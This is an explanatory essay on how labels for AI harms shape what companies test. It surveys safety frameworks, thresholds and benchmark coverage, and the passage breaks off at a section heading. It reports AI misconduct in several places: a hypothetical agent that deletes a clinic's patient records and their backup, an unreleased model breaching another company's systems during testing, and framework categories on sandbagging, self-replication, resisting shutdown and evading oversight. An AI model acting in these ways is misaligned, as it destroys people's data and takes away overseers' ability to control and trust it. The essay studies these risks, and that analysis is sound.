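# How AI companies' framing of catastrophic risk shapes what gets measured

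## What are AI harms called, and why does the name matter?

Companies, regulators and researchers have no common vocabulary for the harm that AI systems do. When a system causes damage, one person may call it a *bug*, a separate, reproducible fault that an engineer can fix directly. Another may call it *misuse*, the deliberate use of the system to cause harm, and a third may call it *misalignment*, a tendency of the model itself to act against what its developers or users intend. The choice of name matters most for *catastrophic risk*, the chance of mass death or very large damage. Some laws set a threshold, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Evidence about this risk has to come from tests and from smaller failures that somebody noticed, recorded and categorized, because nobody can estimate it by counting past AI catastrophes.

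People disagree about how AI companies' choice of words affects the evidence about AI harms. Some accuse the companies of describing serious failures as small and fixable. Others accuse them of talking up catastrophe, which makes their products sound powerful and draws attention away from ordinary harm.

Communication scholars call this kind of choice *framing*, which means describing a problem so that one cause, one responsible party and one remedy stand out. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, listed four things a frame can do: define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgment and suggest a remedy. In Entman's example, American reporters during the cold war picked out certain foreign civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as aggressors and recommended support for the other side. Leaving information out of a frame can matter as much as including it.

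The best-known evidence that wording can change decisions, which Entman also cites, is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When the same programme was described as one in which 400 people would die, 22 percent did. The effect is large, but the participants were answering a one-off question about an invented disease, and engineers and regulators know much more about their subject than the participants knew about the disease. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone.

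Political scientists have come closer to studying what organisations do. Weiss (1989), in *The powers of problem definition*, studied how the US government came to treat its own paperwork as a problem. She described a problem definition as an account of causes and consequences combined with a theory of how to improve things. Deborah Stone sorted the causal accounts into four kinds of story, which the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* lists as accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent. In an accidental story, the cause is fate or luck, as with a hurricane. In an intentional story, a person or group knowingly did harm. Carelessness is classed as inadvertent, because someone acted on purpose but did not want the result. Much of the dispute over AI vocabulary is about whether inadvertent harm gets its own name.

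### Misuse, malfunction and society-wide risk

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contains the classification with the broadest international backing; its advisory panel includes nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. *Misuse* includes fraud with cloned voices, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. *Malfunctions* are cases where a system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways. *Systemic risks* result from widespread deployment across society and the economy; the report's two examples are labour market disruption and the weakening of people's ability to make their own informed choices. "Society-wide risk" is a clearer name for this last group, because "systemic risk" has a different meaning in European law.

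Bengio and colleagues warn that the groups are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive". They discuss manipulation under misuse, for example, but note that some of the harm, such as users' dependence on AI, is unintended. The 2026 edition also deliberately omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

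The malfunction group includes both a chatbot inventing a fact and *loss of control*, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. A programmer would call some of these failures bugs and others misalignment, and would look for them in different ways, so classifying a failure as a "malfunction" isn't enough to determine which test to run.

### Accident, misuse and structure

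An earlier scheme divided harms into *misuse*, where people used AI unethically and usually with malice, and *accidents*, where the system behaved in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories look only at the last step in the chain of causes, the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policy then focuses on that step too, by restricting access or punishing the culprit in cases of misuse, and by asking for more careful engineers in cases of accident. They proposed adding a *structural* perspective, which covers the incentives and competition around a technology. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. The trains ran as intended, but their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, which on one reading of the evidence helped to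 bring on the war, though historians still argue about this.

Their AI example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, which is where the accident frame directs attention. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the collision. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. More tests of the vision system would not have revealed who disabled the brake or why.

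The AI researcher David Krueger (2023) made a sharper objection in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster). Krueger argued that "accident" excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world. Krueger thinks a more likely cause than either is negligent deployment by people who are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everybody for a large personal gain. In Stone's terms, this is an inadvertent cause, which the division into accident and misuse leaves out.

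Replies to Krueger's post disagreed about whether "accident" implies that nobody is at fault. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or firm did wrong. Krueger conceded that this was a good point, but still worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful. Steven Byrnes added that President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that failed in 1979, had "accident" in its title and assigned plenty of blame. Olivier Coutu, however, noted that road-safety specialists are giving up the word because it suggests that nobody is at fault. Another forum post, *Proposal*, recommends "accident risk" for the danger Krueger had in mind. It argues that nobody accepts good intentions or one expert's brilliant plan as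 sufficient when working with heavy machinery, and that the word would bring that stricter practice to AI.

Nobody in this exchange had data on how readers interpret the word "accident." The examples suggest that it implies blame where an institution exists to investigate accidents, as in aviation and nuclear power, and excuses people where none does. If so, the effect of a label depends heavily on whether an institution is already in place to act on it.

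### Side effects and systemic risks

"Side effect" has at least three meanings, and they differ over who bears the harm and who has to look for it.

In medicine, a side effect is an unwanted effect of a drug that a patient takes for some benefit. The patient who may suffer it also hopes to get well, and can weigh the risk against the benefit. Drug manufacturers must also look for side effects in trials and list them, but an AI company that calls a harm a side effect takes on no such duty by using the term.

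Economists use the related term *externality* for harm to people outside a transaction, such as those living downwind of a factory. These people neither benefited from the product nor agreed to the harm, so the product's usefulness is a much weaker reason to accept it. To find such harms, researchers have to study people who never used the product.

The technical sense of "side effect" comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the direct path is quicker and breaking the vase doesn't reduce the reward. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets, walls and countless other things, and nobody can list them all. A system whose objective covers only one aspect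 of the world has no incentive to protect the rest, so it can cause major disruption for even a tiny gain on its task. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) attributes such effects to models that leave out parts of the environment, and regards some incompleteness as inevitable.

One remedy that Amodei and colleagues considered is to penalise change. In the simplest version, the designer reduces the reward by the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the present state of the world and its initial state, but the robot would then resist every change, including those that other people make. A better version compares the present world with the world as it would have been had the robot done nothing. But if the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box, suddenly doing nothing is unsafe. Researchers have nonetheless built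 tests on the idea. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes a simulated environment in which an agent must get from one place to another without changing its surroundings irreversibly.

The technical and economic senses overlap in that Amodei and colleagues call avoiding side effects a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, which is what people really care about. They reason that a side effect everyone likes doesn't need to be prevented. The medical sense is more distant because it implies that somebody has already weighed the harm and accepted it. Krueger's comment that "a known side-effect is not an accident," made in answer to one of the replies, applies here.

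"Systemic risk" causes more trouble, because laws use it. The term has its longest history in finance, where it refers to the breakdown of an entire system rather than its individual parts, as when one bank's failure causes others to fail (Carey, 2025, *Regulating Uncertainty*). The EU AI Act, the EU's main AI law, uses the phrase differently. *Article 3* (European Commission), the Act's list of definitions, defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", with a significant effect on the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Weapons, cyberattack and loss of control are central cases.

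Bengio and colleagues classify all three as misuse or malfunction, and reserve "systemic" for what happens when very many people use AI. The two meanings are therefore nearly opposite. The EU treats systemic risk as something to look for in a model, and officials can presume it from the amount of computation used in training. Examining a model would not reveal systemic risk in the International Report's sense, because the harm comes from widespread use, and a fairly ordinary system could cause it. The meanings overlap somewhat, since the EU definition also mentions society as a whole. Still, a company that says it has "assessed systemic risk" may have tested one model for help with weapons and never looked at jobs. Carey adds that the Act leaves many key decisions about what counts as a systemic risk to the companies that provide the models.

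Even the word "safety" has broadened in meaning. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from the usual engineering definition, freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. It finds that in AI the word now also covers systemic injustice, existential risk and milder harms to mental wellbeing. Two firms can therefore both report "safety" results after measuring entirely different things.

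### An agent deletes a clinic's records

In a hypothetical case, a small medical clinic uses an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step computer tasks by itself. A software vendor built the agent on a large AI company's model. One Friday the server is nearly full, and a receptionist types, "Clear out the old patient files." The agent deletes all 9,000 records that show no visit in the past two years, then deletes the backup, which also takes up space. Some of those patients have appointments on Monday, and the records of their allergies and prescriptions are gone.

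Suppose an inquiry then establishes four facts. The delete tool should have prompted for confirmation but did not on a job of this size. The vendor's user guide forbids using the agent on records with no copy elsewhere. The agent's log shows that the model detected the upcoming appointments and continued. Hundreds of other clinics have given similar agents the same power to delete.

| Label | Cause | Test to run | Whom to tell | Who pays |
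|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | The confirmation step failed on a large job | Repeat the job on a copy of the records, before and after the repair | The vendor's engineers | The vendor, unless its contract limits this |
| Misuse | The receptionist gave an order that the user guide forbids | Give the agent reckless or forbidden orders and count how many it carries out | The clinic's management | The clinic or its insurer |
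| Misalignment | The model put finishing the task above the obvious wish to keep current records | Run many simulated offices with vague orders and measure how often the agent destroys things it should keep | The company that trained the model, perhaps a regulator | The model company, if a court agrees |
| Society-wide risk | Clinics handed over the power to delete before anyone had set rules for backups | Survey clinics for access rights, backups and losses | Health authorities | Patients, insurers and taxpayers |

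All four rows accurately describe the same Friday afternoon, but an organisation that uses only one will miss part of the problem. If the vendor calls it a "bug", its engineers repair the confirmation step, repeat the job, watch it pass and close the case, and nobody measures how often the model overrides an obvious wish. The model would then still have that tendency when used in a hospital network or a power company. If the vendor calls it "misalignment", the confirmation step may stay broken in every other clinic while researchers run simulations.

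"Misuse" fits worst, at least as Bengio and colleagues use the word, because the receptionist meant no harm. A vendor might still use the term. The EU AI Act's term *reasonably foreseeable misuse* fits better. It means use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour, and it requires no malice. It also makes the vendor look responsible, because a vague order on a busy Friday is highly predictable and the vendor should have planned for it.

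Some duties apply whatever a failure is called. The European Commission's text defines a "serious incident" largely by its outcome, so if a patient was seriously harmed because the allergy record was missing, it would make little difference whether the vendor called the failure a bug or misalignment.

### From label to policy

The claim that names shape measurement is really a chain of smaller claims:

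label → owner → test or report → evidence → policy

The name given to a harm determines which team, company or agency is responsible for it. That group chooses a test or files a report, and the results become the evidence available to lawmakers when they act, though any of these steps can fail.

The name given to a harm doesn't always determine who is responsible for it. The clinic's contract may already have settled who answers for lost data, and a company may send everything it calls a bug and everything it calls misalignment to the same ten people. Those responsible may be willing to measure a harm but have no good way to do it, as the trouble with penalising change shows, or they may never hear of it. Bengio and colleagues note that victims of AI-enabled fraud often hesitate to report it because they are embarrassed or fear further harm. Counts of this fraud are therefore unreliable,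 even though everyone agrees that it is misuse.

Even when a risk is labelled accurately and the right team tests for it, the result can be misleading. The same authors describe an "evaluation gap", in which results before release do not reliably predict how a system behaves in the world, and report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Policymakers also sometimes act before there is evidence. EU legislators added systemic risk to the AI Act late in the drafting, after the release of ChatGPT, and Carey describes the risks as still speculative and diffuse.

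What a company measures might also shape the names it uses. Weiss found that policymaking produces problem definitions as well as starting from them. Something similar could happen inside a company if a team that already has a good test for one kind of danger tends to describe new problems in terms of that danger. The best evidence on which way the influence runs comes from cases where a company renames an event while the facts stay the same. If the tests, the reports or the people responsible change afterwards, the new name probably contributed. If they don't, something else determines what gets measured, such as cost, technical difficulty or the law.

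## How do AI companies classify the risks of their own models?

AI companies describe catastrophic risk most carefully in their *safety frameworks*, the published rules on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

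These documents mostly don't present catastrophic risk as a bug or a side effect. OpenAI and Google define their severe risks by what a malicious person could do with a model, or by what a model might do once people lose control of it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to side-effect language, because it pairs each of the main risks with a benefit. Biological and chemical capabilities, "in addition to unlocking discoveries and cures", can make weapons easier to build, and OpenAI introduces cyberattack and AI self-improvement in the same way. This resembles the medical sense of "side effect", though the term is an outsider's paraphrase. OpenAI also promises in the framework to hold back a dangerous model, and in the worst case to stop developing it, so the wording hardly makes the risk sound minor.

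### Thresholds, research topics and everything else

OpenAI sorts risks by what it has promised to do about them. It tests each new frontier model in three *tracked categories*: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. It then compares the results with two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development. In the biological and chemical category, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or could carry out the whole process of making one without people.

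OpenAI studies five other dangers as *research categories*, without setting thresholds for them. Four concern the model's own conduct: acting alone for long periods, underperforming on tests, copying itself and resisting shutdown, and undermining the safeguards around it. The fifth is nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI moved out of the tracked group because nobody can fully study the risk without classified expertise. This gap in testing is due to limited access to classified information rather than to how people describe nuclear war.

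OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of 2021) and either immediate or irremediable. In the chain from label to policy, a risk is named first and tested for afterwards. The measurability condition partly reverses that order, because OpenAI does not give a risk the label that would require testing unless its researchers can build or find a test that closely reflects the danger. It is sensible not to set a threshold that nobody can check, but this also means that a risk can rank lower because it is hard to measure, however severe it would be.

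OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to satisfy California's AI safety law and the code of practice under the EU AI Act. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation, but the two documents set different thresholds for severe harm. The Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so its financial threshold is less than a hundredth of the older one.

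Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sorts risks into two groups, one for misuse and one for AI research and misalignment. Google sets "Critical Capability Levels", points at which a model could do severe harm if the company took no precautions. Since April 2026 it has also set lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches the tracked level for *stealth and situational awareness* when it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

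| Document | Has levels or tiers | Studied or exploratory | Handled elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | Long-range autonomy; underperforming on tests; self-replication; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological | Persuasion, through usage rules and misuse investigations |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Cyber; chemical and biological; loss of control (tiers partly exploratory) | Harmful manipulation; nuclear and radiological | Influence operations, mainly through monitoring after release |
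| Google, Frontier Safety Framework, 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; AI research; stealth | Harmful manipulation, which has a level marked "exploratory" | Less severe risks, through Google's general responsibility practices |

The other companies' lists look similar. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control, and Meta describes the loss of control section as new. At the end of 2025, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) had two broad categories, malicious use and loss of control. By June 2026, the framework (2026) had separate domains for offensive cybersecurity, loss of control and harmful manipulation, among others. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) leaves less capable models to the company's general AI governance programme.

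Anthropic is harder to fit into the table. Its first policy tied fixed capability levels to required precautions. The version in force since July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), centres on risk reports, a safety roadmap and external review, with notes on the old levels in an appendix. GovAI's commentary says honesty about what a company can do is better than commitments it won't keep, but GovAI's verdict depends on how Anthropic carries out the change. It is now harder to check a model against a threshold, so readers have to judge the argument in each report.

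### A model crosses a threshold

In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might belong in its Critical risk category for cybersecurity. A few weeks earlier, another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold.

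The breach and the evidence about Astra came so close together that nobody can say how much of the slowdown the Critical category caused. The category did lead to one measure. On August 7, after deciding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI began to require monitoring whenever the model ran with tools. Previously, it had required monitoring only during training and evaluations. The company estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Some training and evaluations of Astra continued because they already met the stricter rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the company confirmed the Critical rating in September, the first time it had given any model that rating.

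The breach also exposed a limit of the framework, because most of OpenAI's obligations under it begin at release and this model got out during testing. OpenAI had mainly monitored its internal use of frontier models and its most advanced training runs, not every run in which a model could use tools. The company now wants safeguards that go beyond the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) confirms that a rewrite is under way.

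Whether OpenAI has applied its other document at all is in dispute. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleging that OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier, including one for loss of control, but published none for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law, and it did publish results under its older Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project objects that this framework has no loss-of-control assessment. The framework has no category by that name, but OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement partly because it could threaten human control, and studies self-replication and the undermining of safeguards as research topics. OpenAI therefore covers some of the same risks under other names, but a regulator would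 not find a single published judgment on loss of control.

### Persuasion leaves one list and joins another

Until April 2025, OpenAI tracked persuasion, a model's power to change what people believe or do, as a category of risk. It dropped the category, arguing that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that the risks did not fit its criteria. It now addresses them by banning the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, setting rules for how its models behave, and investigating influence operations. OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion fails. A likely candidate is the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, because propaganda tends to work slowly and other people can answer it.

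In September 2025, Google's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a Critical level for "harmful manipulation". A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. Google accepts that such harm would spread more slowly than some other kinds and that society has defences against it. It treats these as reasons to avoid very costly security around the model, but it still keeps the category.

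The category came with a way of measuring it. *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (Axios, 2025) reports that, according to a Google DeepMind representative, the company had developed new evaluations with human participants. In a March 2026 study, Google DeepMind (2026) recorded people's attitudes and then randomly assigned them to a comparison without AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without such instructions. The researchers then measured attitudes again and looked for changes in behaviour. They also measured how well the manipulation worked and how readily the model attempted it. Flynn and colleagues present the new category as a way of putting earlier research on manipulation into practice, so in this case measurement seems to have helped produce the category.

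By October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) included a full, separate assessment of manipulation, with threat models and external testing. However, its tests of safeguards against misuse cover only cybersecurity and weapons. Google's rules would not require safeguard tests for manipulation if the model fell short of the manipulation level. Google also treats manipulation only as misuse, which leaves out the unintended dependence on AI that Bengio and colleagues noted.

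OpenAI later brought the category back, but without a pre-release test. Harmful manipulation is one of the four systemic risks in the company's 2026 document for regulators, and the only one without tiers. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That preference is reasonable, because influence operations depend on accounts, networks and audiences, which laboratory tests don't reproduce well.

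Manipulation most likely returned because of the law. OpenAI wrote the document to satisfy the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and used the code's four headings. xAI also cites the code in the edition that includes manipulation. Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, does not include manipulation among its three catastrophic risk areas. These are only a few companies, and Google had its own research to build on. But the pattern suggests that a regulator can more easily get a company to add a risk category to its framework than to measure that risk.

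### A framework as a measuring instrument

Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that safety frameworks estimate it from things that can be observed, much as a court might estimate a defendant's chance of reoffending from a criminal record. The company combines test scores, expert attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour and the conditions of use into a level on a scale. The result has *validity* if the level reflects catastrophic risk, and *reliability* if different evaluators would arrive at the same level.

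Kasirzadeh applied this to Anthropic's 2023 policy and found six problems. Two concern the definition of catastrophe, which covered only devastation that an AI model "directly caused" and that would not have happened without it. This left out models that feed an arms race or contribute to a war through several intermediate steps. It also left out groups of models that are each safe alone but that an attacker can use together by splitting a harmful job among them. Both objections are versions of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's complaint that people look only at the last link in the causal chain.

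The definitions have since improved in one respect. OpenAI's document for regulators covers a model that will "materially contribute" to mass death, which is much broader than covering only models that directly cause it. But the same sentence limits the definition to harm from a single incident, so it still excludes damage that builds up over years across many products. OpenAI's older requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable also excludes much of that damage.

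Kasirzadeh also objected to numerical thresholds without a stated justification, because a company that wanted lighter duties could argue for setting the threshold at a higher death toll. OpenAI's two thresholds illustrate this problem. The company acknowledges that its documents may define catastrophe differently, and legal duties explain the lower threshold, but neither point establishes which threshold is the better measure of catastrophic risk.

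The tests are another weak point. *Red-teaming*, in which people try to make a model misbehave, depends on the skill of the testers, and failing to find a danger does not prove that there is none. OpenAI similarly treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. Kasirzadeh also objects that the top of Anthropic's scale had no fixed end, and that outsiders had no way to hold a developer responsible for rating a dangerous model as safe.

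xAI's 2025 test for misalignment, which it labelled a "loss of control" risk, is probably the worst case of weak validity. According to the blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company considered a model acceptable if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty. The post argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A model could be fairly honest in a questionnaire and dangerous with control of a computer network, or the reverse. The threshold also did little to constrain xAI. According to a later version of the post, the company soon released a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, and said this was no serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant.

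*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' frameworks against risk management standards, and every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. The review found that companies often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. It also found that they concentrate on risk categories chosen in advance and have no defined process for noticing new threats. Several frameworks have changed since then, but nearly all are still based on a fixed list of categories.

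### The charge that companies exaggerate

Other critics think that AI companies talk about catastrophe too much. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, accuses AI executives of pointing to future dangers to make present ones look small. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives observed it. In May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter about existential risk. European politicians were then negotiating the AI Act with discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information in mind. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the letter's words and praising the industry's voluntary rules, and Kayser-Bril says the president later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

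The sequence suggests, but does not prove, that the letters changed the law or that the signatories meant them to. Kayser-Bril doubts that executives agreed on a plan, and thinks they more likely saw that the story worked. People who sincerely feared extinction would have signed the same letter. The alarm of 2023 also worked against the companies, because EU legislators added duties for the most capable models after ChatGPT appeared. If the alarm had been purely a distraction, it would not have led to those duties.

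Survey evidence also counts against part of the charge, that warnings about catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms to society, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about immediate harms. Across the experiments, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

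Hoes and Gilardi provide good evidence that the public can worry about two risks at once. But Kayser-Bril's accusation is mainly about politicians, whom the experiments did not study, and reading a few headlines only weakly approximates three years of lobbying. Legislators also have a limited number of hearings, and a company's safety team has a limited budget, so whether one risk distracts parliaments from another remains an open question.

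*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) makes a different and, I think, stronger accusation.

Some critics argue that AI companies use talk of existential risk and of an arms race with China to set their own safety standards lower than older industries would accept, especially for military uses. They compare this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, the nuclear engineer who pioneered quantitative risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, and held that in a democracy engineers should estimate a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept.

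By that standard, the frameworks look odd. OpenAI's figure of 50 deaths describes the size of a disaster, but the company has published no limit on how probable one may be. Its leaders also make the final decision, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee.

Some companies' rules also take rivals' models into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that it announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google counts a rival's poorly protected model as a reason to think that its own release adds little danger. This reasoning can be correct about the additional harm from one release and still let standards slip gradually across the industry. The delays to Astra are evidence to the contrary, since a catastrophic risk category led a company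 to slow down at considerable cost.

### Different words for different audiences

The charge of exaggeration applies best to the open letters of 2023, because their signatories were addressing politicians and the press and included no tests. It applies less well to Anthropic (2026), a proposal for legislation published that June, in which the company listed biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control among four catastrophic risks. Anthropic also asked for mandatory testing and a government agency with power to act on the results, which a company that only wanted attention would have little reason to do.

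The OpenAI and Google frameworks, which regulators and specialists read, neither dismiss catastrophe as a bug nor dwell on extinction. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) still uses the plain terms "misuse" and "misalignment" for the dangers of releasing a model. Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint about who sets the standard applies to these documents more than Kayser-Bril's complaint does. xAI's lenient honesty threshold of 2025 comes closest to playing down a severe risk, though xAI kept the risk's alarming name.

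Companies can talk quite differently about harm that has already happened. Kayser-Bril notes that in a March 2026 trial over addictive design, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products.

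## Which harms get tested, and where does the money go?

No leading AI company appears to publish a testing budget broken down by type of harm. The safety frameworks list the dangers that companies test for, and OpenAI has estimated what its monitoring costs. But outsiders can't tell whether any company spends more on tests for biological weapons than for loss of control, or how either amount compares with the routine cost of catching false and offensive answers.

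Two public sources give indirect evidence of which harms get tested and where the money goes: the *benchmarks* researchers publish, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that anyone can use to score a model, and the rewards companies offer outsiders for reporting faults, known as *bug bounties*. Neither is a good substitute for a budget. Counting benchmark questions overstates spending on cheap tests, because a multiple-choice question costs almost nothing to run, while a trial with human participants or a month of expert red-teaming is expensive. A bounty's top reward can be high even if the company hardly ever pays it.

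### What 194,955 questions test

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined six benchmarks with a total of 194,955 questions. They chose five because large AI developers cite them in public reports, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of very hard academic questions. They used an AI model to match every question with the dangerous abilities and tendencies listed in the code of practice for the EU AI Act. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's labels agreed well with those of human experts.

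The model assigned 104,640 questions to *hallucination* (stating something false as fact), 56,249 to discriminatory bias and 36,258 to unreliable performance. A question could count more than once. It assigned 31 to offensive cyber skills, 17 to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, five to autonomy, and none to evading human oversight, self-replication or AI research. Prandi and colleagues then grouped the abilities and tendencies under the code's four systemic risks.

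| EU systemic risk | Questions | Share of all questions | What most of them test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88% | Factual errors and social bias; 642 concern manipulation itself |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | General harmful or unlawful tendencies; 17 concern these weapons |
| Cyberattack | 1,595 | 0.8% | Unlawful tendencies; 31 concern offensive cyber skills |
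| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Misalignment, mostly through exam questions on ethics |

The 88% figure for manipulation is an artefact of how the questions were grouped. The code doesn't link the abilities and tendencies it lists to the four risks, so Prandi and colleagues made the links themselves and put hallucination and bias under manipulation. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions. A wrong answer to a factual question there counts as a hallucination, and therefore falls under manipulation, even though getting a fact wrong isn't manipulating anyone. Questions directly about manipulation, persuasion or deception make up 0.3% of the total.

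The loss-of-control row shrinks in the same way. Of its 844 questions, 813 were included because the model classed them as tests of misalignment, and most of those are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories. An AI system could answer them correctly and still delete the clinic's records. Without those 813, 31 remain, or about one in every 6,300 questions.

The raw totals have other problems. MMLU's exam has fewer than 16,000 questions, but Prandi and colleagues counted 115,700. Their count matches the full download, which includes roughly 100,000 practice questions that testers don't use to score models. Averaging across the six benchmarks reduces the effect of this overcount, and hallucination still leads, with 61.6% of the relevant questions in a typical benchmark. The classifier also labeled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use abilities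 harmfully, and the same number as testing hallucination. Humanity's Last Exam is an academic exam, so the first figure, which makes up more than half of the weapons row, is very likely a mistake.

The count also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues' survey of company documents lists SecureBio, a biosecurity benchmark that both OpenAI and Anthropic use, but they left it out of the six. They also acknowledge that companies commission confidential tests from outside evaluators, but reply that tests nobody can see don't help hold a company to account. That's a fair complaint about transparency, but the count still can't show what companies fail to measure in private. OpenAI's and Google's frameworks show that both companies do have tests for weapons and cyberattack.

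The zeros are the most reliable result, since errors of this kind could hardly have hidden many questions on self-replication. They are also unsurprising, because an exam can test whether a model knows what self-replication is, but a tester has to give the model tools and a computer to find out whether it can self-replicate. Prandi and colleagues suggest that the imbalance arose because AI safety research first dealt with failures people could already see, such as bias and misinformation. If so, old habits and the ease of running exams explain much of the gap, which could exist even if nobody described loss of control as unimportant.

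### Agent benchmarks fill some of the gaps

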